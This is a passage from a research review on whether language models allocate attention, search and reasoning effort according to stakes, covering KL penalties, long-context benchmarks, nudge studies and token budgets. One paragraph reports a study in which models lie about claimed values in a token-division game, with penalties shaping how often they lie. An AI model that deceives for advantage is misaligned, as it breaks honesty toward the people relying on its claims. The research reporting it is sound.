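Designers usually add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty for reasons other than the cost of information. According to Leibfried and Grau-Moya, entropy bonuses improve exploration and robustness and reduce an agent's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. In language-model training, the KL penalty keeps the model close to one whose behaviour the developers already know. Without it, training may produce odd responses that score well with the preference model but that people wouldn't like.

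Methods published in 2025 and 2026 for training reasoning models differ in whether they keep the KL penalty. Many build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The original version of GRPO includes a KL penalty. *REX-RAG* (2025), which trains models that retrieve documents, and *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, both keep it, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it a key ingredient. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, citing earlier evidence that models can do better without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the developers' two chips didn't have enough memory to hold both the model and its reference.

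When training includes the penalty, the formula for the best policy is only a guide to what training produces. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that the usual version applies the penalty to each token separately and doesn't account for how an early token can lead to larger departures from the reference later. The reference can still influence the policy after the penalty is removed, because training starts from the reference and GRPO limits how far each update moves the policy.

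### After training

These terms affect an agent only while it is learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues weaken the penalty during learning, as the agent's estimates of reward improve. In the grid worlds, their method therefore approaches ordinary learning without a penalty. They chose this schedule so that an information cost wouldn't limit the agent's final performance. Their agent pays for information early on, when its estimates are poor, and hardly at all by the end.

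The penalty used to fine-tune a language model applies only during training, but its effect remains in the model's parameters. Suppose training left the response from the earlier example with a probability of 0.13, and a user then writes that ten times as much depends on the answer. A decision-maker who still faced a β of 0.5 would choose the better response almost every time. The finished model follows a rule learned during training, with no β to balance against the new stakes.

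Mu and colleagues' manager is a different case, because its network adds random noise to what it observes before it sets wages. The noise remains after training, and later layers can't recover the information lost to it. The network can vary the amount of noise with what it observes, and it adds the least in the first round. But if the penalty for observing output were removed, the manager would keep setting wages from equally noisy observations until someone retrained it.

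## Does what a language model overlooks in a long text depend on how much it matters?

A trained language model has no information cost to weigh against the stakes, but training may still have taught it to use important facts and skip trivial ones. Researchers have spent several years testing what models overlook in long texts, but nearly all the tests vary the position of a fact or the length of the text, not how much the fact matters.

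The best-known early experiment is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They also had models look up one entry in a long list. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy in these tests was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. The later paper extended the work to questions that combine facts from several documents.

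### How researchers measure neglect

In the simplest test, called a needle in a haystack, researchers plant a sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises this design on three grounds: a single sentence is very limited evidence, it is easy to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the task is a poor guide to real uses.

Other tests require more than finding one sentence. In MRCR, the text is a long conversation in which a user keeps requesting essays and poems, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. In GraphWalks, the text lists the links in a network, and the model must follow them for a set number of steps.

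NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) avoids using the same words in the question and the planted sentence, so a model can't answer by matching words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

Researchers can also lengthen a text while keeping the evidence the same, which separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the problem.

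In most of these tests, the model learns from the question what to look for, but the decision-maker in the hazard problem isn't told that a hazard is worth checking for. A failure on these tests therefore shows that the model couldn't find or use a fact, not that it treated the fact as unimportant.

### What recent models still miss

Some models no longer miss simple facts planted in a long text. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 facts planted in a document close to the model's input limit, regardless of their position. The test was small, and McKinnon works at Google.

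Harder searches still go wrong as texts get longer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts of 8K to 1M tokens. Their scores average performance over all lengths up to a limit, with longer texts counting for more:

| Model | Overall score, up to 128K tokens | Overall score, up to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
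| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 |

These figures understate the decline, because one of the three parts of the score uses the same texts in both columns. On MRCR alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 85 to 50. The 50 includes the shorter texts, so the model's average between 128K and 1M tokens must have been about 45. But it scored 98 on learning to classify items from examples in the prompt, so length doesn't harm every ability equally.

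Near-copies of the answer make it harder for models to find, even when the length of the text stays the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 128K tokens. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added eight near-copies, each with one pair of words swapped.

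In a related task, models had to find every sequence that met a condition instead of just one. The list contained only one matching sequence, so the answer was the same. Most models did much worse, but Opus 4.6 improved.

The small models in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) scored poorly on NoLiMa even in fairly short texts. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, answered 36.7% of questions correctly at 4K tokens and 17.2% at 32K. On a more ordinary question-answering test, its accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

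A fact's position in a text also still affects how well models handle it, but the pattern varies. *HELMET* (2024) tested texts of up to 128K tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end, and often better with facts in the middle than at the beginning. *MGAL* (2026) found that accuracy was still lowest in the middle for tasks involving single words and whole paragraphs, but not for tasks involving sentences. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that large models usually recall the end of a text better than the opening, but reports one case of the reverse.

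### Longer texts with the same evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put all the evidence for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. They also asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24 percentage points lower than with short inputs.

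Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
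| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These models are small and fairly old. Larger commercial models did better with blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly at 30,000 tokens, although GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is finding the relevant evidence. It adapts NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Both papers may be right, since Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find. In their experiments with 26,250 tokens of essays, having Mistral first copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from that copy alone raised its score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%.

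### Why length and position matter

One cause is the dilution that sparse methods such as entmax can prevent. If the token that an attention head needs scores 8 more than every irrelevant token, its softmax weight in a text of T tokens is

e^8 / (e^8 + T − 1)

In softmax attention, a token whose score is 8 above the score shared by all the others gets 43% of the weight in a text of 4,000 tokens, 8.5% at 32,000 and 0.3% at a million. To get half the weight in a text of T tokens, it would need a lead of ln(T − 1), which is 8.3 at 4,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million.

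Similar distractors reduce the right token's weight much more than irrelevant tokens do. Ten tokens that score 1 less than the right one together take as much weight as about 11,000 irrelevant tokens. In a text of 4,000 tokens, they reduce the right token's weight from 43% to 17%. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar effect on NoLiMa. Passages that a search retrieved as relevant to the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

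*MSA* (2026) attributes the decline in GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on longer inputs to dilution by irrelevant text. The paper's own model, which uses sparse attention, lost only 8.8% of its score as inputs grew from 16K to 100 million tokens. But this model also encodes position differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

Position encoding could be one reason models overlook text. Many models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. These scores may be unreliable at distances that were rare in training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts the encoding to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. Even with this adjustment, the NoLiMa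 score halved between 4K and 32K tokens.

Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that neither dilution nor distance is the only cause. Masked filler gets no attention weight, so it can't dilute anything, but it does put the evidence further from the question. In another experiment, they kept the distance the same by putting blank space before the evidence and leaving the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

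Causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones, may favour the opening of a text because every later position can use it. Masking is less likely to explain why models favour recent text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found the same preference in diffusion language models, which don't have to predict words in order. These models did best when the relevant examples came immediately before the question.

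Models may also learn from their training data which positions matter. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that ordinary training never emphasises that any part of a long text can be crucial. The researchers trained a Mistral model on questions about short passages within texts of 4K to 32K tokens, and report that this largely overcame its tendency to miss information in the middle of long texts.

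But position also matters in lists of only a few facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) identified internal signals that mark whether a fact was mentioned first, second and so on. Inserting the signal for one position could make a model answer with the fact mentioned there. This worked best for the first fact and less well towards the middle, but in eight of nine lists it worked better again for the last. It also worked less well for positions with similar signals, so models may confuse facts in the middle because the signals for their positions are too similar.

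### Layout, blank space and the Shannon cost

Position effects are evidence against the Shannon cost, under which the layout of a text doesn't matter (prediction 5). The Shannon cost could still hold if useful facts were more common in some positions during training, because a model that favours those positions would then be following a sensible rule it had learned. The success of retraining supports this explanation.

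The effect of blank space is harder to reconcile with the Shannon cost. Blank space contains no information about the problem, so the same answers require the same mutual information with or without it. Under this cost, adding blank space should therefore not change accuracy, even when it comes before the evidence.

The harm from similar distractors also counts against the Shannon cost, just as people's difficulty with similar mixtures of balls did.

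The evidence on the price of information (prediction 2) is weak. Models use a smaller share of what they read as the text gets longer, which fits the prediction if we treat a longer text as a higher price. But dilution or a noisier signal would produce the same result without any price.

Errors towards a default (prediction 4) are easier to find. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about things that the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B invented an answer 42% of the time at 32K tokens and 54% at 128K. It seems to default to giving an answer, and more often when the text is longer. Blurred information would have the same effect, as in Gabaix's noise example.

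Planted-fact tests provide little evidence about facts that rarely vary (prediction 3), because the planted fact is nearly always present and the question asks for it. To test this prediction, researchers would have to vary how often a warning appears across many documents without telling the model to look for it.

### Telling a model that the answer matters

A model should use more information when the stakes are higher (prediction 1), and the easiest way to raise the stakes is to state them in the prompt. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on difficult academic tests. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but not in a predictable direction. The forum post *prompt framing changes llm performance and safety* reports that threats raised scores on a programming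 test by 2.6% and lowered them slightly on two other tests, while urgency lowered scores on hard science questions by 6.8%.

Promises of money can change what a model reports about itself without improving its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an offer of money raised a small Mistral model's pre-task rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85, but the model's performance fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied hypothetical payments by 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger payments made the choices of Qwen, an open model, less consistent. Removing the payments hardly affected GPT.

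Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested rewards that language models had ranked highly. They had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to rank the outcomes for each model. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

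The judges preferred the text written for a reward (a highly ranked outcome) in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead directly exhorted the same models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. Length may explain part of this effect, since the exhortation made essays, abstracts and reports longer and the judges tended to prefer longer ones.

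Stakes may have more effect when they change the task's payoffs. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), models divided 100 tokens according to the value each one claimed, and false claims carried a penalty of 0, 80 or 250. The penalty affected lying more than the instructions or the difficulty of the task did. In another game, which only restated the incentive in words, the average effect was about a fifth as large. But the games differ in other ways, and lying is not the same as overlooking a fact.

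High stakes can also make a model more cautious without necessarily making it better informed. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found a direction in a model's internal representations that distinguishes high-stakes prompts from low-stakes ones. Adding this direction to the representations made the model's replies to everyday questions more hesitant.

### Facts that actually matter

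In a medical record, some facts matter a great deal even if nobody says so. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models real hospital records and asked them to choose medicines from a list. In one case, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin. Chen and colleagues describe such mistakes as oversights that can be avoided without reasoning, although avoiding this one requires knowing that enoxaparin is a form of heparin.

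When the allergy list was repeated at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 117 of 137 such mistakes. So they could usually use the allergy information, but its importance hadn't been enough to make them use it. The median prompt was only about 3,100 tokens long.

This is the closest case to the hazard problem, because nobody tells the model to check for an allergy. But the repetition changed the fact's position, frequency and emphasis together, and some borderline mistakes might have disappeared after any change to the prompt. The comparison also includes no trivial facts, so we can't tell whether models overlook allergies less often than less important facts.

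*LABEL* (2026) compares facts of different importance by pairing a benefit and a danger for each drug. When a passage stated the danger, models used it just as well as they used a stated benefit, so they did not appear to prioritize dangers, though a single passage gave them little chance to overlook anything. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, larger ones were 18.3 points better on benefits but only 5.0 points better on dangers. The paper attributes this difference to ordinary prose mentioning dangers less often. If so, recall depends on how often a fact appears in training texts, even when not knowing it could do serious harm.

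Results are more favourable for clinical guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) picked out 6,632 recommendations for which an error could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model recognised these more often than recommendations in general, but the models didn't always follow what they recognised. Importance may not explain the higher recognition, since safety-critical guidelines may also be better known or more distinctively worded.

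Language models do select by importance when they write a short summary. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), ten-word summaries of medical trials usually included the condition being treated, whereas the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. This ranking reflects what a summary normally contains, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a treatment might need the statistical result most.

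### The same sentence with different stakes

None of these studies varies a fact's importance while keeping its position and wording fixed, and there appears to be no clean test of this kind. Such a test could use shipping records of about 100,000 tokens in which one sentence says whether a container's seal is intact or broken. The model would have to release the container or hold it for inspection. The instructions would list 20 reasons for holding a container, including a broken seal, and give the loss from releasing one that should have been held.

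Researchers would then change only the number that states this loss. Because no new words would point to the seal, a better result couldn't come from a hint about where to look. In a separate condition, they would keep the loss the same and add a warning that mistakes are very serious. Comparing the two would separate the effect of a larger loss from the effect of the warning. They could also train copies of the model with different penalties for mistakes, to test separately how stakes affect the rule the model learns.

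The test should measure how well the model tells broken seals from intact ones, not how many broken seals it catches. At L = 5, the decision-maker in the hazard problem catches 96% of hazards and stops in only 6% of safe cases. With information as poor as it had at L = 2, and assuming the noise follows a bell curve, it would have had to stop in about 70% of safe cases to catch as many hazards.

The researchers should repeat the test with the sentence at the beginning, middle and end of the records. If attention responds to stakes, the differences between positions should shrink as the loss grows. They should also ask about a trivial detail, such as the container's colour, because a higher loss might improve the model's reading of everything. They should keep the length of the model's written reasoning fixed, or the model could improve just by writing more.

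### Text outside the context window

A fact's importance can make no difference if the model never receives the fact. When a text in the ATLAS tests exceeded a model's context window, Huang and colleagues removed the middle. If the window holds 128,000 tokens and the text has a million, a fact placed at random has about one chance in eight of being kept, whether it is a trivial detail or a drug allergy.

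Truncation resembles the hard limit on capacity in Sims's model, but it removes text by position alone instead of selecting by importance. Developers can improve on this by deciding in advance what to keep. When records were too long, Chen and colleagues removed the earliest hospital events but always kept the patient's background, including allergies, so people rather than the model judged what was likely to matter.

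Losing text can even improve a model's work. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages over many rounds of conversation and found that a 10,000-token limit could improve Claude 4 Sonnet's results, at least on a subset of 12 conversations. The older text apparently interfered with the model's work.

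## When a model can choose what to read or how long to think, does it choose well?

An agent can open another file, run another search, or stop and answer. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can write more or fewer of them. These choices come closest to the problem economists model, because more searching or thinking uses money, time or tokens that the system could save.

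### When another look is worth its price

The value of information is the expected payoff from acting with it minus the expected payoff from acting without it. An agent should keep gathering information while its value exceeds its price, and then act.

Suppose that one case in ten in the hazard problem has a hazard, and that file A mentions it in 70% of those cases and file B mentions it in the other 30%. At L = 3, opening A reveals a warning in 7% of all cases and avoids a loss of 3 each time, so opening A is worth 0.21. If A contains no warning, the probability of a hazard falls to 3.2%, and opening B is worth only 0.10.

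| Loss L | Value of A | Value of B after finding nothing in A | Best plan at 0.15 per file | Best plan at 0.30 per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.10 | Open A only | Open neither |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.19 | Open both | Open A only |

The agent opens more files when the stakes are higher (prediction 1) and fewer when the price of opening a file is higher (prediction 2). In harder problems, it also has to look more than one step ahead. For example, one file may name a person's employer and another may give the employer's address, so neither is worth opening alone.

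Ranking the options is not enough either. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) studies agents that acquire tools in order of a language model's relevance scores. An agent can't use these scores alone to decide when to stop acquiring tools, because they aren't probabilities that it can weigh against a price.

Even a small model can follow a stopping rule if it is given the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three boxes, one of which held a prize. Each check multiplied the final reward by a number between 0 and 1. The model matched the reference strategy in 94% of games when the prompt stated each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 23% when it didn't. The right choice depends on those probabilities, so the lower figure isn't evidence of bad judgement.

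The reference strategy is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. The strategy isn't always optimal in the form Ding and colleagues give. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ = 0.6, following it means checking the most likely box, which earns at most 0.48 on average, while guessing immediately earns 0.50.

### Paying to uncover cells

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight language models with people in a game that earlier researchers had designed for human players. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding 0 to 10 of every prize. The prizes' values are visible and add up to 30 points, but the counts are hidden, and revealing each one deducts 2 points. Random choice earns 150 points and optimal play earns 183.64. In half the games, the player could also accept a default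 basket before revealing anything.

| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.03 | 178.28 |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.58 | 175.61 |
| o3-Mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.08 | 177.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.50 | 179.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |

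Without a default, the best models did about as well as people, but both achieved less than 40% of the possible gain over random choice. GPT-4o Mini revealed too much, often whole rows or columns. Uncovering all 25 cells of the largest grid deducts 50 points, more than the 33.64 that separate optimal from random play. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing anything. These opposite mistakes led to similar earnings, so a low score alone doesn't show whether an agent revealed too much or too little.

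Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed how many cells they bought. Showing them examples of human play made GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro behave more like people, but didn't make the models less sensitive to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented.

The default was the basket with the most prizes in total. People ended up with it 88% of the time when the game offered it and 51% when it didn't, while GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time. Cherep and colleagues call this hypersensitivity, but these models earned slightly, though not significantly, more than people. The default was usually a good basket, and accepting it saved the cost of looking. A rationally inattentive player who knew how the game picked the default might well do the same.

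Suggestions did more harm. At the start of some games, the game recommended a random basket and revealed its largest count for free, which gives little information about the rest of the basket. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. Every model earned significantly less than people in these games. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, some models switched less often than people, but the models still switched to worse baskets.

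The test closest to prediction 2 lowered the charge for revealing one prize's cells from 3 points to 1. The share of people who started with that prize rose from 58% to 81%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share rose from 66% to 93%. But when the cells with the lower charge weren't the best ones to open, every model started with them more often than people did. The models responded to the charge but gave too little weight to the information's value.

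These are old models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that more reasoning makes the strongest models less sensitive. The improvement is expensive. In games with a default, GPT-5's low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal one, and the medium setting about 100 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's games cost about three times as much with a default as without one, so an offer that could save the effort of looking increased the effort of thinking. (In experiments with six leading models that operate a computer screen, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) finds that reasoning weakens defaults but strengthens social cues.)

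### Buying data, searching and asking

Models from 2026 also prefer cheap information when they can see the prices. In *SLDBench v2* (2026), agents buy experimental results to find a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size. They typically bought cheap results before more expensive ones. Hy4-Preview bought 40.4% of the available results for 3.44% of their total cost. This fits prediction 2, but buying cheaply left some experimental conditions unobserved, and a misleading first batch could lead the agent to choose all its later purchases badly.

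The choice is harder when the value of a search depends on what the model already knows. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 factual questions and let it look up documents once, at the price of multiplying its reward by a stated γ between 0.1 and 0.65. It should search if

γ × (chance of being right after searching) > chance of being right now

If searching gives a 58% chance and γ is 0.5, the model should search when its own chance is below 29%.

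| Strategy | Share of questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and a corrected estimate of its own chance | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model searched almost every time, whatever the price. With reasoning, it responded only weakly to the price and tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.62 between them. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.03 by rescaling the confidence using other questions. With the corrected figures in its prompt, the model searched much more when the price was low than when it was high.

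*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) measured the value of searching directly by having an agent continue from the same point many times, with and without permission to search. On one set of 400 questions, searching raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, from 69.4% to 73.6%, and used 5,760 more tokens per question. If tokens cost $1 per million and a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the extra tokens cost the equivalent of 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, so searching is worth the cost on average, but it would not be at twice the token price.

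On a larger set of questions, the gain from searching varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, so searching helped a great deal on some questions and not at all on others. The forecasting methods that Ning and colleagues fitted to past results explained less than 2% of this variation. A language model's own forecasts of the gain did worse than assuming the same gain for every question.

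The effort of deciding whether to search can also outweigh the benefit. Under one rule, the agent answered twice without searching, then searched only if the answers disagreed. This saved 3,451 tokens compared with always searching, but the two trial answers used 2,210. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 points, so at the price above the rule was worse than the best fixed policy.

An agent that searches at the wrong times may take full account of the price of searching but, unlike the decision-maker in economic models, be unable to predict which searches will help.

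Agents that can question their users face the same decision. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected benefit of a question and subtract the burden it puts on the user. Across four kinds of task, from a guessing game to medical diagnosis, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its advantage reached 1.36 units of utility when the burden of asking was high. The designers supplied the stopping rule, so its success doesn't show that language models weigh stakes unaided. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a way to test that, using tasks in which a solver can compute how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The tasks also include matched facts that leave the plan unchanged. If an agent asks about both kinds of fact equally often, it isn't choosing its questions by importance.

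### Choosing where to attend

A model can also choose among passages it already has. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, researchers divided long texts into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and instructed models to declare which chunks they needed as they wrote. The software hid the other chunks until the model requested them or the full text. These declarations are choices about what to consult, whereas attention weights are not.

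Across 15 tasks, Gemma-4-31B attended to 45.8% fewer tokens in total and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. Qwen-3.6-27B attended to 19.6% fewer and lost 2.1 points, though the reduction in tokens ranged from 5.8% to 31.1% across runs. The instructions made answers longer, so on three tasks Qwen attended to more tokens than without them. Nobody had trained the models to do this. Smaller models lost more accuracy.

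The models had first read the whole text, as in Joshi and colleagues' tests of sparse attention, so skipped passages could still affect the answer. The models also followed instructions about when to narrow their attention, and attending to more text didn't lower any payoff. The experiment therefore shows that models can select passages, but not whether they would select fewer if each additional passage reduced their payoff by more.

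### Thinking longer on harder problems

Writing more reasoning can be worthwhile for the same reasons as opening another file, but harder problems don't always deserve more of it. Suppose the chance of a correct answer after t tokens is 1 − e^(−t/d), where d measures difficulty, and the model can't tell whether its current answer is right. If a correct answer is worth v and each token costs c, the best length is

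t = d · ln(v / (c·d))

or zero if d is above v/c.

| Difficulty d | Best length when an answer is worth 10,000 tokens | Best length when an answer is worth 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,498 | 1,844 |
| 2,000 | 3,219 | 4,605 |
| 4,000 | 3,665 | 6,438 |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 7,330 |
| 12,000 | 0 | 6,130 |

The best length for a model's reasoning rises with difficulty and then falls, because a very hard problem isn't worth attempting. Higher stakes raise the best length at every difficulty, most of all for hard problems. So a model that writes more on hard problems isn't necessarily weighing costs against benefits.

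Reasoning models generally write more on harder problems. *Think Fast* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with how often models answered the same questions correctly without reasoning. For o3-mini the correlation was about −0.7, so it tended to reason longer on questions where an immediate answer was more likely to be wrong.

People's thinking times show a similar pattern. De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared them with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026).

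Long questions take more time to read, which could explain part of any match between how long people and models spend on a question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length and still found a clear correlation for one open model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a parallel in content moderation decisions. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence, although one model, o4-mini, used more tokens on items that took people longer.

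Critics of the comparison point to overthinking, where a model writes at length about a trivial problem such as 2 + 2, and suspect that models have learned to be wordy. Hu and Wang reply that GPT-OSS wrote more for harder sums than for easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons, often in proportion to how hard people find them. Both claims can be true, since a model may rank problems correctly by difficulty and still write too much for all of them.

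Users can often set a model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Hu and Wang found that in GPT-OSS this setting hardly changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, and the match with human times stayed the same. They conclude that the setting limits how much the model may write, while training has already determined how it divides its effort between problems. If so, the setting is more like Sims's cap on capacity than a price per unit of thinking.

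Other models respond more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to its top setting on a science test increased reasoning's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, spending on reasoning rose by about 80%. Such increases often brought only small gains in accuracy. Here the user decides whether the extra accuracy is worth paying for.

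### Points in a shared budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether models think more when more is at stake. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for each exam. Each question showed how many points it was worth, and the models could skip questions or answer them in any order. One version assigned each question from 1 to 15 points at random, so the points were unrelated to difficulty and position. The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a question correlated with each of its features.

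| Questions in the exam | Points | Difficulty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.48 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. On 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on only 23% of the questions. In one version of the 10-question exam, the models used an average of 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given 40,960 tokens for each question alone. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the easy questions came first and were worth the most.

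When told to plan their token budget, the open models attempted more questions but did not favor the more valuable ones. With 20 questions, giving each an equal share of the tokens would have raised the score by 5 points on average. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with programming questions.

This is strong evidence against prediction 1 for these models, because the points were part of the task and didn't depend on whether the model believed a threat or a promise. A cap on capacity can't explain the result, because a decision-maker with a fixed budget or a bounded-optimal program should still move its effort to the questions that yield the most points per token. The method for assigning tokens to questions is approximate, but it is unlikely to have missed a strong effect of points, because it detected a strong effect of position.

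### Learning under an explicit price

The results so far in this section come from models that were not trained on the price or budget they faced, except where designers supplied a rule. Developers can instead include a price in training, for example by subtracting λ from the reward for each reasoning token. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) used a related method to train a model to choose no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning at the start of each answer. The average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. The reduction was largest on easier problems, reaching 76% on a test of school mathematics.

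*CODA* (2026) starts from the kind of objective economists use, the benefit of an answer minus a penalty for its tokens, but makes the penalty per token depend on how difficult the problem is for the model instead of keeping it uniform. If designers set a lower penalty on hard problems, longer reasoning on those problems partly reflects that choice and isn't evidence that the model has learned when longer reasoning is worthwhile.

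Training can teach a model when to stop gathering information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task with 14 options, where inspecting an option to learn its value uses up points. In one example, a model without this training found the best option early, worth 93.29 points, but went on to inspect all 14. The inspections used 134 points, so it finished with −40.71. The trained model chose the same option after eight inspections, which used 27 points, and finished with 66.29. In another example, the untrained model committed too early and could no longer buy the item that would have returned the most later on.

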